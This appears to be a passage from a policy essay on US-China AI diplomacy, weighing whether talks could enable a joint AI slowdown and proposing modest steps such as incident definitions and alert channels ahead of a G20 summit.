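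Sheehan's plan doesn't depend on trust, and its domestic measures don't depend on common knowledge of a shared concern. If "cooperation" means measures that each country would want anyway, the plan is a good objection to the strong reading, that cooperation can't begin without such knowledge. A joint slowdown is different because each country has to predict whether the other will slow down too.

Talks of the kind Sheehan wants could improve that prediction, but perhaps not enough. He says they build confidence in the other side's understanding rather than its intentions. Suppose the United States thinks China has a 60 percent chance of joining a slowdown if it seriously tests for loss of control, and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. If good answers in the talks raise the United States' estimate that China tests seriously from 40 to 75 percent, as in the example above, its estimate that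 China will join rises from 30 to 47.5 percent. A moderately concerned United States needs 50 percent, so it would still race.

Sheehan also insists that the talks must not be used to trade safety for chips. He argues that half-hearted safety work, done as a concession, won't succeed, and that the United States should walk away if China wants only a bargain. This is convincing for research, which requires researchers to care about the result, but less convincing for limits that outsiders can check. An inspector can count chips without knowing why the government agreed to the count, and the Cold War superpowers regularly bargained over missiles. If China will accept a slowdown only in exchange for something, refusing to bargain would prevent one.

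Others doubt that the two governments can go much further. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) had offered a similar view after the May summit, predicting that future contacts would manage tensions and test commitments without resolving the main conflicts. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

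Sullivan supports more diplomacy, but his comparison with nuclear weapons helps explain their doubts. Inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can discover everything an algorithm can do. The same model can serve medical research and war. Private companies do most of the AI development in the United States, so a president needs their cooperation. Experts also disagree about how powerful AI will become and how soon.

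These are good reasons not to expect a treaty soon, but the two governments could still go further than the September agreement without slowing either country down. They could define what counts as an incident, name the offices that will send and receive alerts, and write down what Trump and Xi agreed about military decisions. McGuire himself thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. The leaders' next chance to take these steps is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
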